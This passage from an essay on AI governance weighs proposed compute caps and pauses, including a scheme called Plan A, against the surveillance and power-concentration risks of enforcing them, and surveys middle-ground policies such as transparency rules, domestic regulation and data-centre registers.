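| Rule for users' data | Maximum computing (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| No retention, for consumers | 100,000 |
| No retention, with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee | 100 million |
| Retention allowed | 100 billion |

If the world reached all three maximums, about 0.1% of this computing would have either kind of privacy promise. The critique also notes that Plan A has an elaborate system to stop the United States and China from leaving the agreement but nothing comparable to make either government follow the privacy rules.

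One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives. Plan A would put frontier AI in more companies and countries, and the public would know more about how developers trained it. He said the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private computing and without its ban on new open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

A commenter argued that every plan has a close variant that gives more power to the people carrying it out, who would always have reason to choose it. Alexander concedes part of this. For example, a government could adopt Plan A's ban on new open-weight models but drop its requirement that companies share their algorithms.

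The commenter's argument also applies to a world without limits, since leaders can abuse almost any arrangement, but some arrangements are easier to abuse than others. A government that wanted everyone's AI conversations might need only a secret order if the taps were already in place. Without them, it would have to persuade, deceive or compel the companies, and a company might sue, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's demands.

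The objection that enforcing limits would concentrate more power than leaving AI unlimited is a serious one against any plan that gives governments access to what people do with AI. It is weaker against a system that proves only how much computing a training run used.

### Buying time, and AI that strengthens governments

Scher and colleagues say a halt would give people time to create institutions that could govern superintelligence. Alexander makes a similar case for Plan A, arguing that if AI improved gradually and in public over about a decade, legislatures could write rules to protect their authority before the next generation of AI weakened it.

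The enforcing agencies would have the same ten years to recruit staff, win allies and get used to their powers. Congress usually restrained American surveillance after a leak or scandal, and extra time alone did not make it act. A limit would better protect freedom if the law creating it also set dates for specific reforms, such as giving the courts and Congress their own AI experts.

Governments would also gain power if AI were left unlimited. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens "at unprecedented scale". The company uses this to argue that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, agreed that AI tends to centralise power, partly because it could give leaders more loyal staff. He instead supported rules that help small laboratories catch up and opposed any that would leave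 AI to a few large companies.

Their shared premise weakens the critics' calculation, because it means the risk of tyranny without limits cannot be zero. But a cap on training might not lower that risk, because police could keep using existing AI. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) recommends more direct remedies, including bans on facial recognition and limits on how long organisations may keep personal data. A cap would help mainly against abuses that require much more capable AI, such as replacing most soldiers and officials.

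### Policies between a ban and no limits

A government can apply the inequality to each power in the draft agreement separately, rather than accepting or rejecting the agreement as a whole. Someone who thinks AI risk is about 2% might accept a register of the largest data centres but reject undercover operations against owners of a few dozen chips.

Transparency rules are probably the easiest to justify. The critique of Plan A supports two of the plan's ideas: narrowing the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI the public can use, and making public how developers train AI. Both would make it harder for a small group to get exclusive access to the best systems. They could reduce the risk of tyranny as well as the risk from AI, although they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building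 measures before moving to a halt.

**Domestic regulation** could come before any global pause. Manheim wanted governments to monitor large-scale computing and enforce existing laws on AI while they negotiated international rules. Alexander describes an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small systems quickly and examine frontier models closely. He expects it to be too cautious and to block many useful products. The agency would need much less information about ordinary people than a search for every small cluster would. But companies would depend on its approval, so its independence from the president would matter.

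**A short, well-timed pause** might need no new government powers. Alexander describes a "surgical" pause, in which a leading laboratory stops just before it builds dangerous AI and spends its lead on safety research. A laboratory two years ahead could stop for almost two years. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous, and a laboratory only a few months ahead could not wait long.

Narrower international limits could leave enforcement to separate states. Rodriguez and Cox write that under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did. They say about 99% of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centres that owners could declare. Officials could therefore leave most small owners alone at first. Rodriguez and Cox also say that the equipment for checking the large centres might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one.

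Plan A would spread AI more widely than a single national project would. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing power. That would make it harder for one leader to control all the best systems. But more companies and governments could then break the limit, so each country would have to rely more on inspections.

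Moderate measures could become stricter over time. Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a pause meant to be brief had a considerable chance of becoming an indefinite ban. But a government that starts with large data centres can test its safeguards before it asks for more intrusive powers. If officials misuse a register of a few hundred sites, legislators will have good reason to refuse them one that covers every owner of 17 chips.
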